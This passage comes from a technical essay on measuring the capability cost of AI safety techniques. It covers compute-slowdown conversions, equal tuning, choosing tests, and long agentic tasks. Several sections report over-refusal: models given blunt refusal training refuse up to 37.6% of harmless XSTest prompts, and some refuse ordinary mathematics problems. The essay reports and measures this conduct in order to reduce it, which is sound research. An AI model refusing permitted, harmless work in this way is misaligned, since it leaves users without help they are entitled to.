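S is the compute slowdown. If b = 0.05, then 1/b = 20, and a 0.3% rise in reducible loss gives S = 1.003²⁰ = 1.062, so the treated run needs about 6% more computation. In the example above, if E is 1.700, the control run's reducible loss is 1.000, so the rise of 0.003 is 0.3%.

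| Rise in reducible loss | Slowdown if b = 0.05 | Slowdown if b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.3% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 1.81 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 6.73 | 2.59 |

The same formula gives the size of the error in the opening example. A run with 10% less computation would have a reducible loss about 0.5% higher even if the filter did no harm, and the developer would report a slowdown of 1.11.

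Because the exponent 1/b is large, small errors in the loss become large errors in the slowdown. Suppose loss varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002. With one run per arm, the 95% margin on the difference in loss is ±0.0055, or roughly ±12% in computation, so a 6% slowdown could not be distinguished from seed variation. With three runs per arm, the margin is still between 6% and 7%. The estimate of E matters less. If E were 1.500 rather than 1.700 and b stayed the same, the estimated slowdown would fall from 6% to 5%.

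### What gradient masking does to general knowledge

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a conversion of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering* to measure how their technique, selective gradient masking, affects general capability. The technique is meant to collect unwanted knowledge in one part of a model so that the developer can delete it after training. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and chose biology, 3.7% of the tokens, as the subject to remove.

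The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer of the model. Articles labelled as biology could update only this part. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, which taught the rest of the model to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual, so the reserved part could still learn any biology they contained. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

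To express the results as computation, they trained four models without any removal, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve of loss against computation. They used the curve to estimate how much computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach each treated model's loss. Their "compute penalty" is the percentage by which this is less than the computation the treated model used. A penalty of 38% therefore means a slowdown of 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6 times. The table gives the published penalties, with the slowdown in brackets. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

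| Test text | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5% (1.05) | −10% (0.91) | −15% (0.87) |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 38% (1.6) | 7% (1.08) | 67% (3.0) |
| Biology | 99% (about 100) | 95% (20) | 96% (25) |

Shilov and colleagues give the penalty on general knowledge as 6% in their introduction and 5% in their detailed results. These could be the same measurement expressed in two ways, since a penalty of 5.4% means the treated run needs 5.7% more computation to match the untreated run. The estimate averages three runs of a very small model. The loss on text about medicine and chemistry was much larger than either figure.

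The filters appear to improve general knowledge because the filtered runs had as many training steps as the others, and other articles replaced the removed ones. Gradient masking can't replace the biology articles because it needs them to train the reserved part. The comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed budget and plenty of other text, but it doesn't show that biology articles harm a model's general knowledge. Replacing 3.7% of the tokens gives the other subjects less than 4% more text, which is too little to explain a 10% gain by itself. The model may have used the freed capacity for other subjects, or the fitted curve may be slightly off.

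That curve has no irreducible term, E, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. This matters little for a difference as small as 5%, because over a short range a curve without E can have nearly the same slope as one with it. The two curves diverge over longer ranges, so the omission matters more for the biology figures, where the conversion extends down to a hundredth of the original computation.

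### A 7,000-fold slowdown in the domain to be removed

The largest slowdown in this literature measures how well a technique worked. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine while keeping nearby subjects such as biology. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and used a classifier to identify medical tokens. In the most thorough version of the method, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict the marker. They compared this method with removing whole medical documents.

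The researchers estimated the slowdown by comparing each filtered model's loss on medical text with the losses of the unfiltered models. They plotted the unfiltered models' loss against computation on logarithmic axes, joined the points with straight lines, and read off the computation at which an unfiltered model would have had the same loss as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model had used over 7,000 times as much computation as this estimate. For document filtering, the ratio was about 30.

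On subjects that the researchers wanted to keep, the changes were small:

| Test of the 1.8-billion-parameter models | Effect of token filtering |
|---|---|
| Biology questions from MMLU | Slight loss |
| Other science and technical questions | No noticeable loss |
| Non-science questions | No noticeable loss |
| Open-ended instructions (Alpaca) | Very slight loss, from one training seed |

As far as these tests could detect, the method had almost no side effect on capability outside biology. The 7,000 figure measures the method's main achievement rather than this side effect, so it would be wrong to quote it as an alignment tax.

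Even as a measure of removal, 7,000 is a rough number. In a series where data grows in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of the parameter count, so a factor of 7,000 means that the largest filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and used only about 890 times less computation than the largest. Unless Rathi and Radford included a smaller unfiltered model, they had to extend the line well beyond their data.

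The figure also depends on the direction of the comparison. Rathi and Radford, like Shilov and colleagues, calculated how little computation the control model needs to match the treated one. The definition above instead uses how much computation the treated model needs to match the control. The two figures agree when both curves have the same exponent, but here the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly. If their exponent were a fifth smaller and E were zero, they would need about 64,000 times the control's computation to match it, instead of 7,000 times.

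The classifier adds proportionally less compute when the model trained on the filtered text is larger. It combines two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. If each has 224 million parameters, labelling a token takes about 0.9 billion operations. Training the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 11 billion operations per token, so the classifier would add 8% to the training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it would add 0.15%.

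### When to use slowdown instead of accuracy

Compute slowdown works well for changes to pretraining, where both runs still predict ordinary text and the loss averages over many tokens. It can also be measured on models too small for benchmarks. Rathi and Radford found that multiple-choice tests gave no useful signal below their largest model size. Multiplying the slowdown by the technique's overhead gives the total increase in computation. With a slowdown of 1.06 and a filter that adds 0.83%, the total is 1.06 × 1.0083 = 1.069, so the developer should plan for about 7% more computation.

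Losses in accuracy points can't be compared directly across tests. A two-point loss might be equivalent to cutting computation by a few percent on a test where scores rise steeply with model size, but to cutting it several-fold on a test where scores have levelled off.

The unit becomes unreliable after post-training. Training a model to refuse requests or to answer in a certain tone moves it away from predicting web text, so its loss on that text can rise even if the model solves problems as well as before. A developer could in principle plot benchmark scores against computation instead, but that requires a series of post-trained control models. Deleting part of a model can also inflate its loss by making it assign unreasonably low probabilities to certain words. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a simple adjustment to the model's word probabilities before measuring the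 loss.

A second problem arises if the technique raises the irreducible loss. Suppose it adds 0.003 to the loss at every scale. When the control run's reducible loss is 1.0, the slowdown is 1.06, as before. If better training lowers the reducible loss to 0.1, the slowdown rises to 1.84. Once the control run's reducible loss is below 0.003, the treated run can't catch up, however much computation it uses. A developer should therefore report a slowdown together with the model size at which it applies.

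Loss also does not always predict what users will notice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the standard optimiser, AdamW, needed about 1.1 times as much data as one called Muon to reach the same loss. Yet the AdamW model averaged 67.15 over ten benchmarks and the Muon model 66.98. If a safety technique had slowed training by a tenth, these benchmarks might well not have shown it. A developer who cares only about such scores could reply that a slowdown that doesn't affect them is not worth avoiding.

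### Equal tuning

The settings of a training run, such as the learning rate and batch size, can change the result by more than most safety techniques do. Wen and colleagues studied the effect of these settings because papers on new optimisers kept reporting training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, yet few developers adopted the new methods. They suspected that the papers had compared a carefully tuned new optimiser with a carelessly tuned AdamW.

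They tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they started each optimiser from settings close to those in its original paper and varied one setting at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They then fitted a power law with an irreducible term to AdamW's loss, and solved it for the amount of data AdamW would need to match each alternative. This is the same inversion as in the derivation above, with data in place of computation.

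No rival optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW up to twice as fast. Some of the claimed speed-ups were therefore no larger than the gain from adjusting AdamW's learning rate.

Even the remaining 1.1 may overstate the saving. Wen and colleagues counted tokens, which leaves out the extra arithmetic that optimisers like Muon do at each step. A good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%, but that could still cancel most of the gain if the runs were matched on total FLOPs.

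Using identical settings for both runs can favour one of them. An optimiser called Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with 0.1, so any shared value would have favoured one of them. Safety techniques may also change the best learning rate, because a filter changes the data mix and gradient masking changes which parameters receive updates. The developer has usually tuned the existing settings without the technique, so keeping them tends to exaggerate how much capability the technique removes. A researcher who tunes only the run with the technique until its results look good will understate that loss.

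Here are four invented runs, with E = 1.700 and b = 0.05 as before.

| Loss | Existing settings | Settings tuned for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Control run | 2.700 | 2.690 |
| Treated run | 2.706 | 2.693 |

The slowdown is 1.13 when both runs use the existing settings and 1.06 when both are tuned. A researcher who tunes only the treated run would report 0.87, an apparent gain, and one who tunes only the control run would report 1.38. The 1.13 figure is still useful to a developer who has to add the technique without time to search for new settings. The 1.06 figure is a better estimate of the slowdown once people have learned to use the technique.

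Equal tuning requires the same number of trials, equally wide ranges and the same selection rule. The level of safety must also be fixed, because most techniques have a strength setting and tuning for capability alone will lower it. Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed from 3% to 50% of tokens, and the most aggressive ones also raised the loss on subjects the model was meant to learn. The developer should first decide how much removal or refusal the technique must achieve, then compare only the settings that reach that level.

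Both runs must also be complete. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers could cross several times as the rate fell. If a filtered run ends at 90 billion tokens, the control run needs its own schedule ending at 90 billion. A checkpoint taken at 90 billion tokens from a longer control run would have too high a loss, because its learning rate still had further to fall, and the filter would look better than it is.

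Shilov and colleagues used the weaker kind of comparison in a smaller experiment on English and Spanish children's stories. Their masked model finished with roughly the same English loss as a filtered run had 80% of the way through training, which suggests a slowdown of 1.25. If the filtered run's learning rate was still falling at that point, a run planned to end there would have reached a lower loss, and the true slowdown is larger. Their Wikipedia estimate avoids this problem because it uses four finished models.

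### Equal cost per answer

Some techniques hardly affect training but increase the compute needed for each answer. A developer may train a model to reason about a safety policy before it replies, or have a second model check every reply. Suppose the control model normally uses 1,000 tokens per answer and the treated model uses 1,500. Longer reasoning can improve ordinary answers too, so a simple before-and-after comparison may wrongly attribute gains to the safety content that any extra reasoning would have brought.

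| Average tokens per answer | Control model's score | Treated model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 58 |
| 1,500 | 63 | 62 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 65 |

At their normal lengths, the treated model leads by 2 points, 62 to 60, but at 1,500 tokens each it trails by 1. The developer can give the control model the extra computation by raising its reasoning limit, or by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Measuring both models at several token budgets is better than choosing one budget, since here the two models score the same at 2,000 tokens. A strict limit can also mislead. If both models must stop at 1,000 tokens and the treated model uses 300 of them on the safety policy, the test partly measures how often that model reaches the limit before finishing its answer.

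A separate classifier doesn't change the main model's answers, so it affects capability mostly by blocking harmless ones. If it wrongly blocks 0.5% of correct answers, a score of 64 falls to 63.7. A model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token, so a 2-billion-parameter classifier that reads everything a 100-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds about 2% to the compute used. A control run given the same compute would use that extra 2% for slightly longer reasoning.

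Developers can compare the computation a technique adds during use with a training slowdown if they know how much people will use the model. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so a technique with a slowdown of 1.06 adds 3.6 × 10²³. The classifier adds 4 billion operations per token, so it adds the same amount after 90 trillion tokens of use. If the two gave equal protection, the classifier would take less computation only if the model were retired before that point.

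## Choosing the capability tests

Once the two runs match, the developer has to choose what to test them on. A capability suite covers only a few of the tasks a language model can attempt, so it can miss losses on other tasks, and averaging the scores can hide a large loss on one of the tasks it covers. Sun and colleagues designed their method to preserve reasoning. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

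The developer learns more by working out how the technique could do damage and choosing tests that would reveal it than by testing a random sample of tasks. A random sample would give an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but the technique would barely affect most of the tasks in it.

### From mechanism to test

| What the technique does | How it could reduce capability | What to test |
|---|---|---|
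| Removes data on a dangerous subject | The model misses harmless facts from the same documents | Adjacent knowledge, such as ordinary biology for a bioweapons filter |
| Trains the model to refuse | The model reacts to alarming words | Harmless requests that look risky |
| Trains on short safety answers | The model stops reasoning too early | Multi-step mathematics, science and programming |
| Trains on raters' preferences | The model settles on one confident style of answer | Calibration, and variety across repeated answers |
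| Edits or deletes weights | The same weights also served other purposes | Following several instructions at once, and using long documents |

A filter for bioweapons material will also discard some harmless biology that uses the same vocabulary. Ordinary biology is therefore an adjacent capability, a wanted ability close to what the technique targets, and O'Brien and colleagues scored it separately from the rest of MMLU. Separate scores matter because if a filter lowers scores by 15 points in three of MMLU's 57 subjects, the average over subjects falls by only 0.8 points. The suite should also include a few subjects that the technique has no obvious way to harm, such as history. If those scores fall too, the runs with and without the technique may differ in some other way.

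For refusal training, a common test is XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It can reveal unnecessary refusals that mathematics and science tests miss. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on a set of blunt refusals. Its average on four mathematics and science tests rose from 76.1 to 78.0, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 0.4% to 37.6%.

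Preference training needs tests that measure more than the model's most likely answer. If a test scores only that answer, a model that gives the right answer 60% probability scores the same as one that gives it 99%, although their calibration may be very different. Young cites work by Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) that extends the alignment tax to calibration. Average accuracy can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while a second solves every problem half the time. Both average 50%, but in ten attempts per problem the second will solve nearly all of them at least once.

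Weight edits are harder to plan for because a developer rarely knows everything that a set of weights does. An edit could damage a model's ability to find one fact in a long document or to follow five instructions at once. Short multiple-choice questions would not detect that damage, so these abilities need their own tests.

### Reasoning models that learn to refuse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether training such models to refuse harmful requests makes them worse at reasoning. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had fine-tuned from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model on worked examples of reasoning. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, which started from the same chat model but were trained on different reasoning data.

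The team used two safety datasets, each with 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question comes with the same short thought and then a refusal. SafeChain has long chains of thought written by a larger reasoning model. The team trained all the model's parameters for five passes over one dataset or the other. To measure harm, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a classifier count the harmful answers. The reasoning tests were GPQA, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME24 (30 harder problems from a 2024 mathematics contest). The table shows the results for s1.1-32B in percent.

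| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and DirectRefusal by 30.9. After DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than the chat model from which it came. For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only GPQA and the share of harmful answers:

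| Model | GPQA before | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal | Harm before | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 6.3 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 1.2 |

LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain suited the DeepSeek model better because a related DeepSeek model generated the dataset.

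### Short traces or safety content?

Both datasets teach the model to refuse, and the one with long chains of thought reduced capability less. The length of the chains could explain the difference, but so could the questions, who wrote the answers, or how well each dataset works. Training that cuts harmful answers to 0.8% might reduce capability more than training that cuts them to 30.8%, whatever the length of the chains.

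Two placebo runs would help separate these explanations. One would train on 1,000 harmless questions with the same short thought and a brief answer, and the other on harmless questions with long chains of thought. If training on the short harmless answers lowered the score by 30 points, the form of DirectRefusal would explain its damage, whereas if the score did not fall, the refusals would explain it. Huang and colleagues did not run this comparison, and the 2026 follow-ups changed other features of the data.

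In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked s1.1-7B, the model they were about to train, to restate each safety trace and refusal in its own words, changing the wording but keeping the safety content. They kept the original if the restatement was too long or included comments about the instructions. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, which started at 57.8%.

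| Safety dataset | Original wording | The model's own wording | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

The models stayed almost as safe. With DirectRefusal, the share of safe answers fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, and with the other two datasets it hardly changed. A model can therefore learn to refuse harmful requests without most of the damage that DirectRefusal caused. But rewriting replaces one repeated thought with a thousand varied ones and may also make them longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether length, repetition or unfamiliar wording matters most.

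The size of these effects is also uncertain. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues, but their model scored 74.4% on MATH500, while Huang and colleagues' model scored 48.8%. The two teams may have tested with different limits on answer length, or the result may vary a lot from run to run.

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of trace length. They told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then trained the model on its own refusals with that instruction removed. In one variant, they deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless questions. Average accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 44.0% to 42.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. Missing reasoning does seem to lower accuracy, but by far less than 31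 points.

Which model wrote the training data had a larger effect. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size. The DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner by only 11 points, so imitating a weaker model probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Training on unfamiliar text doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a model predicts less well. For Qwen3-1.7B, the STAR-1 dataset had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for the model's own refusals, but training on STAR-1 left its accuracy almost unchanged (64.9% before and 65.0% after).

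The training method also matters. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's capability score by only 0.2 points, but it also made the model only slightly safer, reducing harmful answers on one benchmark from 38% to 33%. This is weak evidence that DirectRefusal can preserve capability, because the model may simply have learned less of everything when trained with LoRA.

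Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed examples in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. In their method, OPSA, the model answers a prompt in its current state, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies better probabilities for each word of that answer. The frozen copy is also given an instruction to refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with training on SafeChain's answers and with training on answers the model had written in advance, as in ThinkSafe. All three methods used the same prompts and updated every parameter. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics, science and programming tests.

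| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.0 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Averaged over the five models, accuracy falls by 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA, which is also the safest on average. But more than half of OPSA's accuracy lead over ThinkSafe comes from one programming test, HumanEval. On the two mathematics tests, OPSA leads by only 0.9 and 1.5 points.

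Together, these experiments make it unlikely that safety content alone caused the 31-point loss. Models can learn to refuse while losing much less capability when the training text resembles what they would have written anyway. Short traces account for part of the loss, but measuring how much would require the missing placebo runs.

### A geometric account

Young's theory, if it holds, would let a developer choose tests by measuring the model before any safety training. It treats safety training as a small push, of length at most B, to the model's internal representations. If α is the angle between the safety direction and the direction of some capability, the largest safety gain ΔS that can accompany a capability change ΔC is

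ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Setting ΔC to zero leaves ΔS = B sin α. At an angle of 60 degrees, the developer could obtain 87% of the largest possible safety gain without changing the capability. To use the theory, the developer would estimate the safety direction and the direction of each capability, then rank the capabilities by tax rate, which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Young predicts that this ranking will match the order of the losses after training, so the capabilities at the top belong in the suite.

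The theory also predicts which losses will shrink in larger models. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly by accident. For a model with d dimensions and m′ capabilities unrelated to safety, the combined tax rate is roughly

τ = τ₀ + m′/d

With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the accidental part of the overlap with safety is 0.024, and doubling the dimensions halves it. The other part, τ₀, comes from real connections between tasks and doesn't shrink. Young expects arithmetic and translation to overlap with safety only by accident, but expects persuasive writing and chemistry to keep some overlap at any model size, because manipulation and dangerous synthesis draw on the same skills.

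All this depends on strong assumptions besides the one that concepts are encoded as directions. The push must be small enough not to change those directions, and one average push must represent what happens across all inputs. The scaling formula also requires unrelated concepts to point in random directions. Young acknowledges these limitations.

Young also cites *Safety Tax* as evidence that reasoning suffers more than other capabilities, arguing that reasoning shares machinery with the decision whether to comply. But the benchmarks in *Safety Tax* all test reasoning, so they can't show whether other capabilities suffer less. In addition, restating the same refusals in the model's own words recovered much of the loss, even though the starting model, and therefore the angle, was the same. This is consistent with the theory, because the formula describes the best possible push, and crude training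 data may produce a much worse one. On that reading, the angle sets a minimum loss for a large safety gain, and the loss in *Safety Tax* was well above that minimum.

### Tests that cannot show a loss

Even a test that matches the mechanism can miss the damage. The most familiar reason is a ceiling effect, where scores are already near the maximum. Qwen3-4B scored 93.4% on MATH500 before safety training and between 92.9% and 93.5% after each of the six methods that Lee and colleagues tried. On the much harder AIME24, the same models ranged from 62% to 73%. Some of that spread is noise, since AIME24 has only 30 problems, but MATH500 could hardly have revealed a modest loss.

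A simple model of test scores shows how much a ceiling hides. If the score p follows a logistic curve as ability rises, a small change δ in ability changes the score by about

p(1 − p) × δ

For δ = −0.2, a model that scores 50% loses 5 points, while a model that scores 95% loses only 1.

Losses are also hard to detect when a model scores near chance. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Qwen3-0.6B scored 25.1% before safety training and between 23.3% and 26.1% after it. If a model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A model that can solve 5% of the questions has an expected score of 28.75%, so losing that ability entirely would lower its expected score by only 3.75 points.

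Contamination means that the test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Suppose both runs have memorised a fifth of the items, and the control run can solve 60% of the others. The control run scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. If the technique lowers the treated run's real ability from 60 to 50, the treated run scores 60, and the measured loss is 8 points instead of 10. But a data filter could produce the same two scores by removing the pages that contained the leaked items. The treated run would then solve 60% of all the items, and the developer would report a loss of 8 points even though the run's real ability was unharmed. AIME24 carries this risk because its problems were public before developers released the reasoning models above. Problems written after training ended are safer.

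Some benchmarks contain faulty items, such as programming tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. If 30% of the items are impossible to pass, a loss of 10 points on the sound items appears as a loss of 7 overall. The faults can also hide a ceiling, because a model that solves every sound item scores 70% and seems to have room to improve. A developer can look for faults by reading a sample of the items that both runs fail. If a model passes an item that no honest solution could pass, that suggests contamination.

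### Refusals and format errors

Most benchmarks give no point for a refusal, an unfinished answer or an answer in the wrong format, so all three look like inability. Xie and colleagues tested knowledge with MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, and allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer. After training on R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Even before safety training it scored only 28.7%, half the score of an ordinary chat model of the same size, probably because its long chains of thought exceeded the token limit.

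Some of the drop in mathematics scores may have come from refusals. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on fixed safety templates kept repeating phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They use this repetition to explain why the trained models' answers to MATH500 problems shared so few words with the original model's. They do not report how many mathematics problems the models refused.

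Format errors can also make safety training look beneficial. Lee and colleagues measured 50.7% on GPQA for Qwen3-8B before safety training and at least 57.8% after each of the six methods they tried, including DirectRefusal. It is unlikely that six different ways of teaching refusal all improved the model's knowledge of science. Fu and colleagues measured 58.8% for the same model without safety training, so Lee and colleagues' baseline was probably too low. The 2-point rise after blunt refusals, described earlier, may have the same cause.

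The remedy is to sort every response into one of four groups: right, wrong, refused, and cut off or unparseable. A classifier can flag the refusals, with a person checking a sample of its decisions, and the test harness can record which answers hit the length limit or couldn't be parsed. Here are invented results on 500 mathematics problems.

| Outcome | Control run | Treated run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 340 |
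| Wrong | 80 | 70 |
| Refused | 5 | 60 |
| No readable answer | 15 | 30 |
| Accuracy on all problems | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on problems answered | 83.3% | 82.9% |

Accuracy fell by 12 points, but the two models were almost equally accurate on the problems each one answered. The last row could still be misleading if the treated run refused mainly the hard problems, so the developer should also compare the two runs problem by problem. Suppose the control run solved 400 problems, and of these the treated run refused 45, gave no readable answer to 15 and got 15 wrong. The treated run also solved 15 problems the control run missed. The new right answers offset the new wrong ones, which leaves 45 problems lost to refusals and 15 to format errors.

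A refused problem is a loss to the user, so the 12 points belong in the report. But the breakdown suggests different repairs. A higher length limit or a clearer instruction may recover the unreadable answers, and training on harmless prompts may reduce the refusals. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts, false refusals on XSTest fell from 42% to 10%, while the average safety score fell from 99% to 96%. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) attributes both false refusals and lost capability partly to shortcut learning, in which a model learns to react to a superficial cue instead of judging the request.

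A developer needs to measure false refusals on the model that will ship, because refusal rates from other people's experiments are a poor guide. Lee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on STAR-1, refused 2.4% of harmless XSTest prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports 36.4% for the same model and dataset, and Sun and colleagues report 30%, apparently also for that model. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which may explain much of the gap.

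### Loss on held-out text

Prediction loss on held-out text, which neither run saw in training, avoids some of these problems. The developer supplies the text and records how much probability the model gives to each word, so the model cannot refuse, run out of space or choose the wrong format. Loss can therefore help separate knowledge from willingness to answer. If a model refuses chemistry questions but predicts a chemistry textbook as well as the control run does, it has probably kept the knowledge. Loss also has no chance level, and no fixed ceiling like the one that makes MATH500 uninformative.

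Average loss can barely change when capability drops sharply, because it averages over every token and a few tokens can decide whether an answer succeeds. Suppose a mathematical solution runs to 4,000 tokens and contains 20 points where the model must choose the right step. If a technique lowers the probability of each right choice by 2%, the chance of getting all 20 right falls by a third, since 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. A model that solved 60% of such problems would now solve about 40%. But the loss rises by 0.02 at only one token in 200, so the average rises by 0.0001, which is far below the variation between training seeds.

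Refusal is also concentrated in a few words. Fu and colleagues compared a small model's word probabilities with those of a copy that had been told to refuse harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of the response, where the model begins to help or decline, and much less after the thirtieth. A change like this would barely affect an average over a long document, even though it determines whether the user gets an answer.

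For a data filter, loss on subjects close to the filtered ones is a sensitive first check. For refusal training or training on safety reasoning, accuracy on complete answers should carry more weight than loss, with refusals and format errors counted separately. If loss and accuracy disagree, reading the responses will usually reveal more than adding another benchmark.

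## Testing on long tasks with tools

An agentic task is one that a model completes over many steps with tools, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or paying a bill found in an email. The model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Tests made of separate questions can miss damage to this kind of work. A small drop in reliability at each step compounds over a long task, and a safety technique can break behaviour that separate questions never require, such as using a tool or carrying on after an error message.

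If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. This is 37% when p is 99% and 22% when p is 98.5%. That drop of half a percentage point per step, equivalent to five more failures per thousand items on a one-step test, reduces the number of completed tasks by two fifths.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same relationship as the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

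H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, the fall from 99% to 98.5% shortens this length from 69 steps to 46.

The researchers also tested models on long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, had made a mistake in more than half its attempts by turn 15.

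Reliability per step fell as the task went on, partly because of the model's own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, later accuracy dropped further. The formula assumes independent steps, so it can understate the damage. Models trained to think before answering did not have this weakness. A safety technique that shortens a model's thinking, as blunt refusal training can, might therefore reduce capability more on long tasks than on single questions, though they did not test that.

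### When the agent repairs its errors

The calculation above also assumes that one error ruins the task. Real agents see failed tests and error messages, and often fix the problem. Let r be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they do harm. Its chance of finishing the task becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))¹⁰⁰

| Share of errors repaired | Control run, p = 99% | Treated run, p = 98.5% |
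|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 22% |
| Half | 61% | 47% |
| 80% | 82% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% |

If both agents repair nine errors in ten, the loss shrinks from 15 points to 4. The technique may also change the repair rate, r. If the control agent repairs 80% of its errors and the treated agent only 60%, the treated agent completes 55% of tasks, a loss of 27 points. Even if the technique leaves step reliability at 99%, that drop in r would cut success from 82% to 67%, and tests of single steps would not detect it. A model that has learned to stop whenever something looks wrong could lose capability this way.

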